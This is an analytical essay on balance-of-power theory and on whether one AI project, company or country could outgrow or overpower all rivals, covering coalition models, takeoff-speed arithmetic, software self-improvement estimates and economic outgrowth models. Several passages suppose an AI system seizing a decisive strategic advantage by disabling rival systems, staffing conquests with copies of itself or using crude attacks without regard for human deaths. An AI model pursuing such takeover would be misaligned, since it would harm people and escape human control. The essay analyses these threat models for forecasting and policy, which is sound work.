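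The basic jungle model leaves out coalitions, which are the main way weak agents could protect themselves. In *Pillage and property*, Jordan (2006) lets any coalition rob any less powerful one. As in the jungle model, the robbery always succeeds and the robbers lose nothing by it. Jordan looks for stable sets, which are collections of possible wealth distributions that meet two conditions. First, no coalition can replace one distribution in the set with another in the set. Second, for any distribution outside the set, some coalition has the power and the motive to replace it with one inside.

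Suppose power equals wealth and three agents hold 50, 25 and 25. The first cannot rob the other two, because together they are as strong as it is. The second and third cannot rob each other, because they are equal. The first could invite the second to help rob the third, but if the first gained even one unit, it could then rob the second, so the second should refuse. This balance holds without any law or police. If one unit moves from the third to the first for any reason, the balance breaks and the first can take everything.

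Jordan found that every stable set contains only finitely many distributions. A follow-up, *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), concludes that the balance of power is "typically too delicate" to support all efficient allocations. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) studied three agents who contribute unequally to a coalition's power and found that in some cases no stable set exists. These models are extreme because robbery uses up no resources and never fails. Real defences would make a balance less delicate by giving agents room for error. Still, the models suggest that the balance of power alone cannot maintain every boundary negotiators might choose.

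### Why a stronger coalition may still lose

Coalitions can also lose when they are stronger than their opponent. Suppose one agent has 40 units of strength and attacks four others that have 15 each. The four have 60 together, and any three of them have enough to stop it.

Because three are enough, each of the four would prefer to be the one that stays out, keeping its forces intact while the others protect it. But if two stay out, the remaining two have only 30 and lose. Larger coalitions have more members who can hope that their own contribution won't be needed.

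A second danger is that one of the four sides with the attacker, which would change the balance from 40 against 60 to 55 against 45. The defector might receive part of the loot, and the attacker would probably leave it until last. In Sonin's model this is a bad deal, because the attacker can eliminate its helper afterwards and cannot commit to sparing it. But an agent that expects the others to make their own deals has little reason to hold out, so a rumour of such deals might break up a coalition strong enough to win. The defenders might also collude to rob someone else.

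Delay can be just as dangerous. If the attacker defeats one victim before the others respond and takes over its 15 units, it grows from 40 of the 100 units to 55, a majority. Qin, one of the states of ancient China, conquered its six remaining rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC, and the last surrendered almost without a fight. The best time to resist is before the first victim falls, but the other agents then have the least evidence of what the attacker wants and the most reason to hope that it will stop.

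The automation in the Foresight Institute's active shield would reduce waiting and delay, but whoever controlled a section of the shield might still be able to withhold that section in a conflict.

### How often have states balanced in practice?

Most accounts of the balance of power rely on modern Europe, where coalitions repeatedly stopped the strongest state from conquering the rest. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests whether this was typical by comparing eight pre-modern and non-European international systems, covering more than 2,000 years, in which states either balanced against a powerful neighbour or failed to. The full case studies are in a companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth.

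The results contradict any theory in which international systems generally tend towards balance. Some systems kept several independent powers for long periods, but in others a single state, such as Assyria, Qin or Rome, came to dominate. The cases show that Europe's experience is not a general rule, and that states in danger of conquest have often failed to unite in time. Eight chosen cases are not enough to estimate how likely a balance is to fail.

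AI differs from these cases in ways that could help either a coalition or a conqueror. Ancient rulers learned of an attack from messengers on foot or horseback, while a modern coalition could detect one in seconds and respond automatically. But an ancient conqueror had to find loyal officials and soldiers to hold what he had taken, which gave his remaining rivals time. An AI system that could staff its administration with copies of itself would need less time between conquests.

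*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, reports similar conclusions from a review of four books. According to the post, the evidence in those books rules out the stronger versions of the theory, but there may be a case for a weak version, in which states respond to one another's power without necessarily producing a balance.

A balance of power that prevents conquest may not prevent war. Scholars of the balance-of-power school expect fewer wars when strength is evenly distributed, while those of the preponderance-of-power school expect fewer when one side is clearly stronger. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, describes the statistical evidence as mixed, with some studies supporting each school. The preponderance view is plausible because a weak agent may give in without fighting, as it does in the jungle.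 Agents that want to keep their boundaries may therefore have to accept some risk of war that they could avoid by surrendering.

### What to measure

According to the theory, the main quantities to measure are relative size, decisiveness and the speed of the coalition's response. Relative size is best measured by comparing the strongest agent with the forces that would actually oppose it. If the leader has 40 units of strength and the other agents have 60 in total, but only half of that 60 is used against the leader, the leader faces 30.

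Acting together matters more to a coalition when decisiveness (m) is high. Raising m from 1 to 4 lowers the leader's chance of winning against all 60 units from 40 percent to about 16 percent, but raises its chance against only 30 units from 57 percent to 76 percent. The agent in the earlier example, which kept the rules as long as its chance of conquest was below 60 percent, would therefore still cooperate at m = 1 if half the coalition were missing, but would attack at m = 4.

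Analysts can learn little about m from a single war, because the stronger side may win whatever the value of m. They would need many contests between forces of different sizes, which they could stage fairly cheaply for attacks on computer networks but not for wars between states. The value of m might also differ greatly between the two, so a lead that was decisive in one could be worth little in the other.

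The time available for a response depends on how fast the leader is growing. If the coalition is R times as strong as the leader, and their strengths grow at continuous rates h and g respectively, with g the larger, the leader catches up after

t = ln R / (g − h).

Suppose the leader has 40 units of strength and the others have 60 combined, so R is 1.5. If the leader's strength doubles every six months and the others' combined strength doubles every two years, the leader will match all of them together in a little under five months. A coalition that needs six months to notice the growth, agree about the danger and assemble its forces will be too late.

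## Could a rapid takeoff carry one AI system past all the others?

The leader in the last example overtook a coalition because it grew faster. Bostrom's argument about AI does not require the leader to follow a faster path. Even if two projects followed exactly the same path a few months apart, the first could become far stronger for a while if the path were steep enough.

He compares the leading project's head start with the length of the takeoff. If a takeoff lasts ten years and the second project is six months behind, the two will stay fairly close. If it lasts a week, the first project will have finished before the second begins.

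Suppose that capability doubles every d, and that the second project reaches each level a time L after the first. At any given moment, the first project is then ahead by a ratio of

2^(L/d).

A three-month lead can therefore be worth very different amounts:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage over the second project |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times |
| One month | 8 times |
| One week | About 8,000 times |

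The advantage is temporary, because the second project reaches the same level three months after the leader's progress levels off. A leader that wants to dominate must act before then, for instance by disabling its rival.

Being many times more capable than a rival also doesn't make an AI system that many times more powerful. A system that was 8,000 times as good as its rival at designing machines would still have to wait for factories to build them, and how much the machines raised its chance of winning would depend on decisiveness. Capability has no natural unit, so a score that doubles on one scale may rise by only a few points on another. The ratios in the table therefore mean little without a description of what the better system can do that the other can't.

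### Would the growth be local or shared?

In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI system able to improve its own design might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within one project, with little outside help. Hanson replied that progress usually consists of many small improvements, which spread as people trade, copy one another and change jobs. He expected a large part of the world to speed up together.

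Christiano later argued that the takeoff would be continuous. Before anyone builds an AI system that transforms research overnight, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that transforms it more slowly, and rivals will already be using systems like it. He has described the takeoff he expects as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

Continuous growth can still produce a large gap. The formula above assumes smooth growth and gives a ratio of 8,000. Continuity matters mainly because it gives improvements time to spread. The second project can then use much of what the first has learned, which shrinks L.

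In the blog post *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala questions whether a large gap is necessary. He argues that an AI system only needs to be good enough at some form of attack to overcome the defences against it. A small edge in one critical field might be enough, even if the system is unremarkable in others. It would also need to be able to rebuild afterwards, because it could not keep running if it destroyed the economy that supplies its electricity and had no way to replace it. How capable the system must be depends partly on its goals, because a system that doesn't care about human deaths can use cruder methods than one that does.

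If Sotala is right, even the ratio of 1.2 in the table could be dangerous in a field where attack is easy. But the danger would then depend on the offense-defense balance rather than the speed of the takeoff, and his argument gives no reason to think that the leader's edge will lie in such a field.

### An argument from history, and its flaw

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could pull ahead even if Christiano were right about the takeoff. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage in that case.

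Kokotajlo began with military history, imagining that states had Elo ratings like those of chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90 percent of the time. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A great power with a 30-year lead could therefore have conquered everyone else.

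He continued that if progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and the leader would only have to keep its lead for a few years.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the objection that a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. In the model, every project can use all public discoveries as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most discoveries to work with, even if the others together discover far more. To stay ahead, it has to outpace each rival individually rather than all of them combined.

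He also thought AI companies could keep secrets for long enough. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but secrets leak more easily from a whole economy than from a company. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Investors or governments might also fund a company for years without requiring it to sell its discoveries.

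In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", and a one-year lead shrinks to six months halfway through the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At Christiano's speeds, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so Kokotajlo's figure requires progress about three times as fast.

A few months after publishing this argument, Kokotajlo noticed a more serious mistake, which he explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and each project gains 100 ideas a year. The rival is then one year behind. If both projects speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, a lead of 100 ideas is only about five weeks.

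Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind stands for discoveries that every project can use.

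How to use the formula 2^(L/d) depends on the same distinction. If each project speeds up only through its own discoveries, L stays the same while d falls, and the leader's advantage rises from 1.2 to 8 and beyond. If all the acceleration comes from shared discoveries, L and d fall together. A three-month lead with capability doubling every year then becomes a one-week lead with capability doubling every four weeks, and the advantage stays at 1.2. A faster takeoff therefore helps the leader only to the extent that the leader's own private work causes the acceleration.

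Kokotajlo concluded that a strong automatic force works against a decisive advantage when progress is widely distributed. But he thought one company could probably gain such an advantage if it was doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also pointed out that a company would not have to defeat a state in war if it could gain control of its government through lobbying and intrigue. Leaks and spying depend largely on people, so they may not speed up as much as the research does. He guessed that a decisive advantage was more likely with AI than in earlier periods of rapid change.

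### How long would the leader have?

A lead is dangerous only if the leader can use it before the others are ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, put this into a model in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. In its simplest version, the first AI system attacks as soon as it can, and the second defends itself as soon as it can. Let A be the time needed to prepare an attack, D the time needed to prepare a defence, and L the second system's lag. The first system prevails if

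A < L + D.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the second system is 15 days behind. Its defence is ready after 18 days, before the attack, so both systems survive. If the attack takes only 6 days and the lag is 60, the attack is ready weeks before the defence and the first system wins. With modest uncertainty added to these numbers, the chance of a single winner in the draft is about 0.3 percent in the first case and almost 100 percent in the second.

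The length of the takeoff drops out of the formula because the model assumes it is the same for both systems. This does not necessarily contradict Bostrom, because speed can still affect A, the time needed to prepare an attack. A system that emerges from its takeoff with greater abilities may need less time to prepare. If that time is shorter than the lag, the attack comes before the second system has finished its own takeoff, so defending quickly cannot save it.

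The model assumes that some attack can permanently disable any undefended rival and that a defence completed in time always works. It also assumes that work on the defence begins only when the second AI system is ready to act. People could build defences earlier, as the Foresight Institute proposes, and the lag would then matter much less.

In later versions of the model, a system that knows it is first will usually attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty. A system that doesn't know whether it is first has more reason to defend, since a hidden rival may already be preparing an attack. Having more rivals adds to the reason to defend, because an attacker must divide its resources and beat all of them in time. Secrecy could therefore protect a leader from its rivals but also make it less sure that it is the leader.

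In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, four teams play two governments and two technology companies racing to build AI that would transform society as radically as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. They report that more than one team often reached the goal on the final turn, so "winners take all" described the result better than "winner takes all".

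The rules make such ties likely. Each turn covers two years, and the facilitator resolves every team's moves at the same time. Two projects more than a year apart could therefore appear to tie, although a lead that long might be decisive in a fast takeoff. The ties also tended to follow a public breakthrough. The facilitator sometimes introduced this breakthrough as an independent discovery, and to that extent shared growth was built into the game rather than tested by it.

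The study does not count how many games ended in a tie. Its evidence is the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the study. They recalled that the theft of AI models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events across all the games, and that it often surprised a team late in the race. The games show what informed players would try, but not how often real thieves would succeed.

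### Could software keep improving itself?

Private acceleration is most likely if an AI company's own systems do its research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this could lead to ever faster progress without more computer chips. Software here means everything that improves AI apart from computing power, including algorithms and training data.

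Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company. They find a way to run each AI researcher with half the computing power, so the company can run twice as many on the same chips. The larger workforce then looks for the next improvement. Having more researchers can speed up progress, but the easiest improvements come first, so each new one tends to require more work.

Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software doubles when research input doubles. If r is above 1, the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work, so each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

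Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, express this as a formula. Each doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the previous one. The number p is smaller if additional researchers get in one another's way or have to wait for computing power. They estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. With p set at 0.5 for illustration, these values give:

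| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 68% longer |
| 1.2 | 6% shorter |
| 3.6 | 22% shorter |

At the median, software would have to double 12 times, or improve about 4,000-fold, before the pace of progress doubled, so in this illustration the feedback loop adds little speed at first. Most of the acceleration comes from the initial replacement of human researchers, which Davidson and Houlden expect to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They define full automation as the point where a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast as a person.

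Software progress must eventually slow as it approaches physical limits, but Davidson and Houlden guess that efficiency could first improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten. Combining these estimates, they give about a 60 percent chance that the feedback loop would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress at least ten. They think progress 30 times faster than today's, averaged over a year, would require a major change in how AI works.

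They measure progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with how efficiently software uses it. Effective compute for AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a project with a three-month lead has about 1.8 times as much effective compute as the project behind it. If three years of progress took place in one, and the second project went through the same acceleration three months later, the leader would have about 6 times as much. If ten years of progress took place in one, it would have about 300 times as much. Weekly doubling, which gave the ratio of 8,000, would require progress about 16 times faster than the recent rate.

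A 300-fold increase in effective compute doesn't make an AI system 300 times as powerful. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase might allow a company to run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a typical one. That would be an enormous advantage in research, though people could still disagree about how much military power it would produce.

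Other forecasts vary widely. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that an intelligence explosion might last years, months, days or even seconds. The forecasters Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that it would continue beyond a single tenfold improvement in algorithms. Davidson and Houlden's median case is slower than *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, but they give roughly a 20 percent chance that actual progress would be faster than in that scenario.

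Much of the disagreement is about computing power. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. New systems may also take months to train. Forethought replies that better algorithms would speed up experiments and training runs and reduce the computing power they need. In Davidson and Houlden's model, extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. If they make up for less of it than the model assumes, the explosion will be smaller or won't happen. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its median estimate of r is so close to the threshold of 1 that a modest error could turn acceleration into slowdown.

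### Signs of the feedback loop in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested whether such a loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. The condition for it is a product of three quantities, each of which gives the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent:

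(software gained from more research) × (research gained from better AI) × (AI capability gained from better software) > 1.

They put the first quantity at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. They use 6.5 for the third, based on how computing power relates to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. The second quantity must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that an AI system that scores one point higher on the index must make research at least 15 percent more productive.

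The best available estimate is that each additional point makes engineers about 9 percent more productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

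Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from employees' self-reports. By this calculation, the loop was not self-sustaining during that period. The result doesn't contradict Forethought's estimates, because those begin only after AI has taken over all the research, and in 2026 people still did part of it.

The loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite an Anthropic test in which models chose how to continue research projects. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model chose better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. If the average is rising, the recent gain could be well above 9 percent a point, and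 the threshold is also uncertain.

Forecasters were less confident that AI progress would accelerate than that AI research would be automated. In August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20 percent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Both forecasts could be right, since a system might do all the research and still be slowed by a shortage of computing power.

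Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI systems could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without improving as much at tasks that give slow or unclear feedback. A company might then be years ahead at training AI but have a much smaller lead in running factories or planning a war. The acceleration might also end quickly. For example, if a piece of software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency.

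Algorithms may also need larger computers before they become useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much recent algorithmic progress has helped mainly in very large training runs. If this continues, a company with a large software lead but too few chips could not turn all of that lead into capability. Rivals would also have more warning, because a large data centre is harder to hide than an algorithm.

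### How far ahead is the leader?

Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between AI companies could grow into large differences in power. By their figures at the time, a company whose AI is three points better on the index than its rival's would be about 30 percent more productive at research if each point adds 9 percent. The rival could offset that with about 30 percent more research effort. If each point adds 15 percent, it would need about 50 percent more. An ordinary difference in budgets might still be enough, but only if the rival noticed the gap and could get the staff and chips.

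Early advantages in AI have not always lasted. In the preprint of their study of Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that in 2019, research talent was concentrated at DeepMind, whose lead seemed likely to grow because its successes attracted more talent. But OpenAI, Anthropic and others became serious competitors. They did so by hiring people and raising money, which would not help rivals catch up as quickly if most research came from AI systems that only the leader had.

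Outsiders usually compare companies by the models they release, which can make a lead look smaller than it is. Suppose the leader uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it, while the second company waits only one month. If the two release equally capable models on the same day, the leader has been five months ahead. This error would be largest during a rapid takeoff, when it matters most, because a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself might have good reasons to release nothing, and outsiders could then think it had fallen behind.

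## Could one agent outgrow the rest by trade and production alone?

An agent with better AI than its rivals might become stronger than all of them combined without breaking any agreement. It could sell its products, build factories with the proceeds and keep going until the others were too small to matter.

Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He considers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. He calls the paper speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

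### How a small lead could become an enormous one

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and if two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. If one economy has an output of 1.0 and another 0.9, the first is 1.11 times as large, and it will still be 1.11 times as large a century later.

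Davidson thinks AGI could make growth superexponential, meaning the percentage growth rate rises over time. Today a factory owner can use profits to buy more machines, but profits can't quickly increase the number of people available to work. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, an economy could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. With technology also improving, each doubling of output could take less time than the one before. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, the argument fails at this first step.

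In a simple version, an economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so that dY/dt = Y². If it starts at Y₀, its output at time t is

Y(t) = 1 / (1/Y₀ − t).

The same two economies then develop as follows:

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 |

At t = 1 the larger economy would be infinite, so real growth must fall below this curve before then. Energy and raw materials are finite, factories take time to build, and technology cannot improve beyond what physics allows.

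The final gap depends on when and how growth slows. If both economies return to the same constant growth rate at t = 0.95, the larger one stays 3.2 times as large as the smaller one, or 12 times as large if they do so at t = 0.99. But if each economy follows the curve up to the same ceiling, say an output of 100, the smaller one reaches it 0.11 units of time after the larger one and the gap disappears.

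In Davidson's example, the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's and both grow at 3 percent a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks may eventually be possible, but doubling every two years is enough for this result.

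### Why the leader needs half the world economy

Unless an economy makes everything itself, its growth depends on more than its own size. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country that produced more than half of world output could refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest, which would also give it a strong bargaining position.

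Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If AI raised American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States' share would rise from a quarter to a little over 70 percent. A similar rise would give China two thirds. The British case only weakly supports either figure, because Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at only 8 percent of world output.

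A group of countries could reach half of world output sooner than a single country could. By the Forethought paper's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5 percent, though their share would fall to 49 percent if Australia left. A lead this small also takes longer to grow. If the group and the rest of the world start at 50.5 and 49.5 and follow the curve above, with time scaled so that the group's output becomes infinite at t = 1, the group produces only 1.4 times as much as the rest at t = 0.95 and 3 times as much at t = 0.99.

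Members of such a bloc would worry, like the robbers in Sonin's model, that their allies might turn on them after winning. If 51 of 100 equally rich people formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25.

Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a country, because its government can prevent part of the economy from breaking away. He also thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could keep a bloc together, and that AI might let members commit credibly to staying. A group of AI agents with no common government or ideology could rely only on such commitments, so it has more reason to worry about members breaking away.

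The leader would also have to manage without foreign suppliers. For example, American chipmaking depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and rediscovering everything ASML knows would take time. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third, which leaves the leader's share unchanged. If output were doubling every year or faster, the leader might consider this a small sacrifice for dominance. It could also avoid a collapse by reducing its dependence gradually.

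But the losses might not be equal. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and everyone else combined produces 40. If the leader's output falls by two thirds and the others' by only half, both sides produce 20 units and the lead is gone.

### Would the leader's technology spread?

Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the leader most convincing. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods partly because they could adopt technology that others had developed. AI has spread in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they rent, or take apart a robot they have bought.

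The leader's own companies would have good reasons to sell abroad. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and American AI would be worth much more combined with them. An AI company might therefore teach a German manufacturer to build advanced robots with the machines it already has. Those robots would then be in Germany and could build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the German manufacturer might also keep most of the profit.

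When an American company sells technology to a German company, both become richer, but America's share of future output falls because Germany learns how to make the technology. Neither company has a reason to consider this loss of share. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many profitable sales or make foreign buyers pay for everything their countries would learn.

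Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A China-led bloc could try the same thing, as could a small group that had seized power in the leading country and used obedient AI systems to control its economy. He is least certain about this part of his argument, because nobody knows how quickly technology would spread after AGI.

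Kokotajlo disagreed that the leader would need to try so hard. In a discussion of the paper, he extended his earlier point that leaks may not speed up as much as research does. If AI made China progress 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to understand a new Chinese product, which would be obsolete by then. He also expected leaks to fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets.

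Davidson agreed about spying but thought sales and publications probably spread more technology than theft does. He also expected copying to speed up along with invention, since the copiers would have AI too and would start with clues that the inventor lacked. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a world where only the leader had superintelligence. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how good everyone else's AI would be.

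Davidson estimated that in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lag could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute. He conceded that a country using the second-best AI might then copy too slowly to keep up. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, after which the followers would have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots still had years of growth ahead, the followers could catch up. Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to begin before software progress leveled off, and to be so fast that the leader would by then have more than half the world's useful industry.

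Kokotajlo accepted that companies would sell their technology abroad but doubted that this would protect the buyers. European colonisers built factories, mines and railways in Africa and India without making those places as powerful as Europe. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but pointed out that a German government could tax robots working in Germany. Colonial rule also rested on force, so the comparison is less worrying for a country dealing with an agent that really respects boundaries.

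### Could a small country or a single company do it?

Kokotajlo thought that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead in a very fast takeoff and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But he acknowledged that if Israel had 5 percent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, the United States would probably catch up quickly.

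He thought a single company might also succeed, by selling popular products and spending the income on raw materials, labour and an economy of robots. The Forethought paper treats this as unlikely but possible. It would be easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that help its rivals. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital, such as machines and buildings, than everyone else combined.

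The world has roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months left before a rival matches its AI. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that physical capital would at first double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

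He later decided that the calculation should begin when the software explosion ends, because the company would then have much better AI than when it reached AGI. This made success more plausible, though he still thought the company would probably fail. In the most likely path to success he could think of, the company had a lead of about six months, about $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that doubled in number in a month at first, and then faster. To get from $250 billion to $400 trillion in six months, the company's capital would have to double every 17 days on average.

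### When does a lead start to sustain itself?

Copying narrows a leader's advantage and reinvestment widens it, and a mathematical model can show which effect is larger under given assumptions. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is temporary, from a decisive economic advantage, which keeps growing by itself and leaves the follower no realistic way to close the gap in time to matter. Such an advantage does not imply that the leader wants to dominate anyone or could do so by force.

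The model compares two economic blocs by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it. If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, the gap in quality (x) and the gap in use (z) change as follows:

dx/dt = βz − ax

dz/dt = ρx − bz

Here a and b are the rates at which the two gaps close as the follower copies and catches up. The number β measures how much AI improves through use, for instance because users generate data, and ρ measures how much better AI increases use. When a and b are positive, the lead grows if

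βρ > ab.

Suppose a and b are both 0.2 a year, so either gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing sustained it. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than the 0.04 product of a and b, and the lead fades. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows. A leader can therefore keep pulling away even while its rival constantly copies it. If better AI also speeds up AI research enough to make a negative, the gap in quality widens even if use contributes nothing to it.

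A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, but it can also protect the lead. A richer bloc can buy more hardware, use more AI, learn from that use and become richer still. If c is the rate at which the hardware gap closes and μ is how strongly extra income increases hardware, the lead grows when

βμ > a(c − μ).

With a and c at 0.2 and β at 0.9, the lead fades if μ is 0.01 and grows if μ is 0.1. In Sytsma's calibration, these values of μ correspond to spending roughly 1 percent and 10 percent of national output a year on AI infrastructure. For comparison, the world was spending about 0.4 percent of its output on cloud infrastructure in late 2025.

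Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The length of the head start mainly affected how large a growing lead became. Lengthening it from 3 months to 24 barely changed how often leads faded, but it raised the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent when capital adjusted quickly.

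These percentages are not probabilities, because the model drew each parameter evenly from a wide range. For the feedback from AI quality to further AI progress, the range was −0.3 to 0.5, so AI progress reinforced itself by assumption in more than 60 percent of the runs. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, about 5 percent, reached such a gap. The results suggest that without a software explosion, economic feedback can entrench a lead but rarely produces an extreme gap within 20 years.

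The model also has no trade between the blocs except capital flows, and it represents copying only through the rates at which gaps close, so it cannot be used to test Davidson's claim that the leader's companies would spread its technology by selling it.

### What favours the largest producer?

Economies of scale could leave a market with a single winner. An AI company pays to train a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on training, and one has 100 million customers while the other has 50 million. Training costs the first company $100 per customer and the second $200, so the first can charge less and attract still more customers. But if both customer bases grow tenfold, the difference falls to $10 per customer. The advantage may also disappear if a rival can copy the model for much less than it cost to train. Sytsma leaves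 economies of scale out of the economic model but notes that they could concentrate the market.

Data from use can also favour the largest company, because more customers show it more of its model's mistakes. This loop between β and ρ was the main cause of only 2 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. The leader usually ran short of hardware as use grew, and reinvestment then became more important. Collecting data from the public also exposes some of what a company has learned, because rivals can buy access and train their own models on its model's answers.

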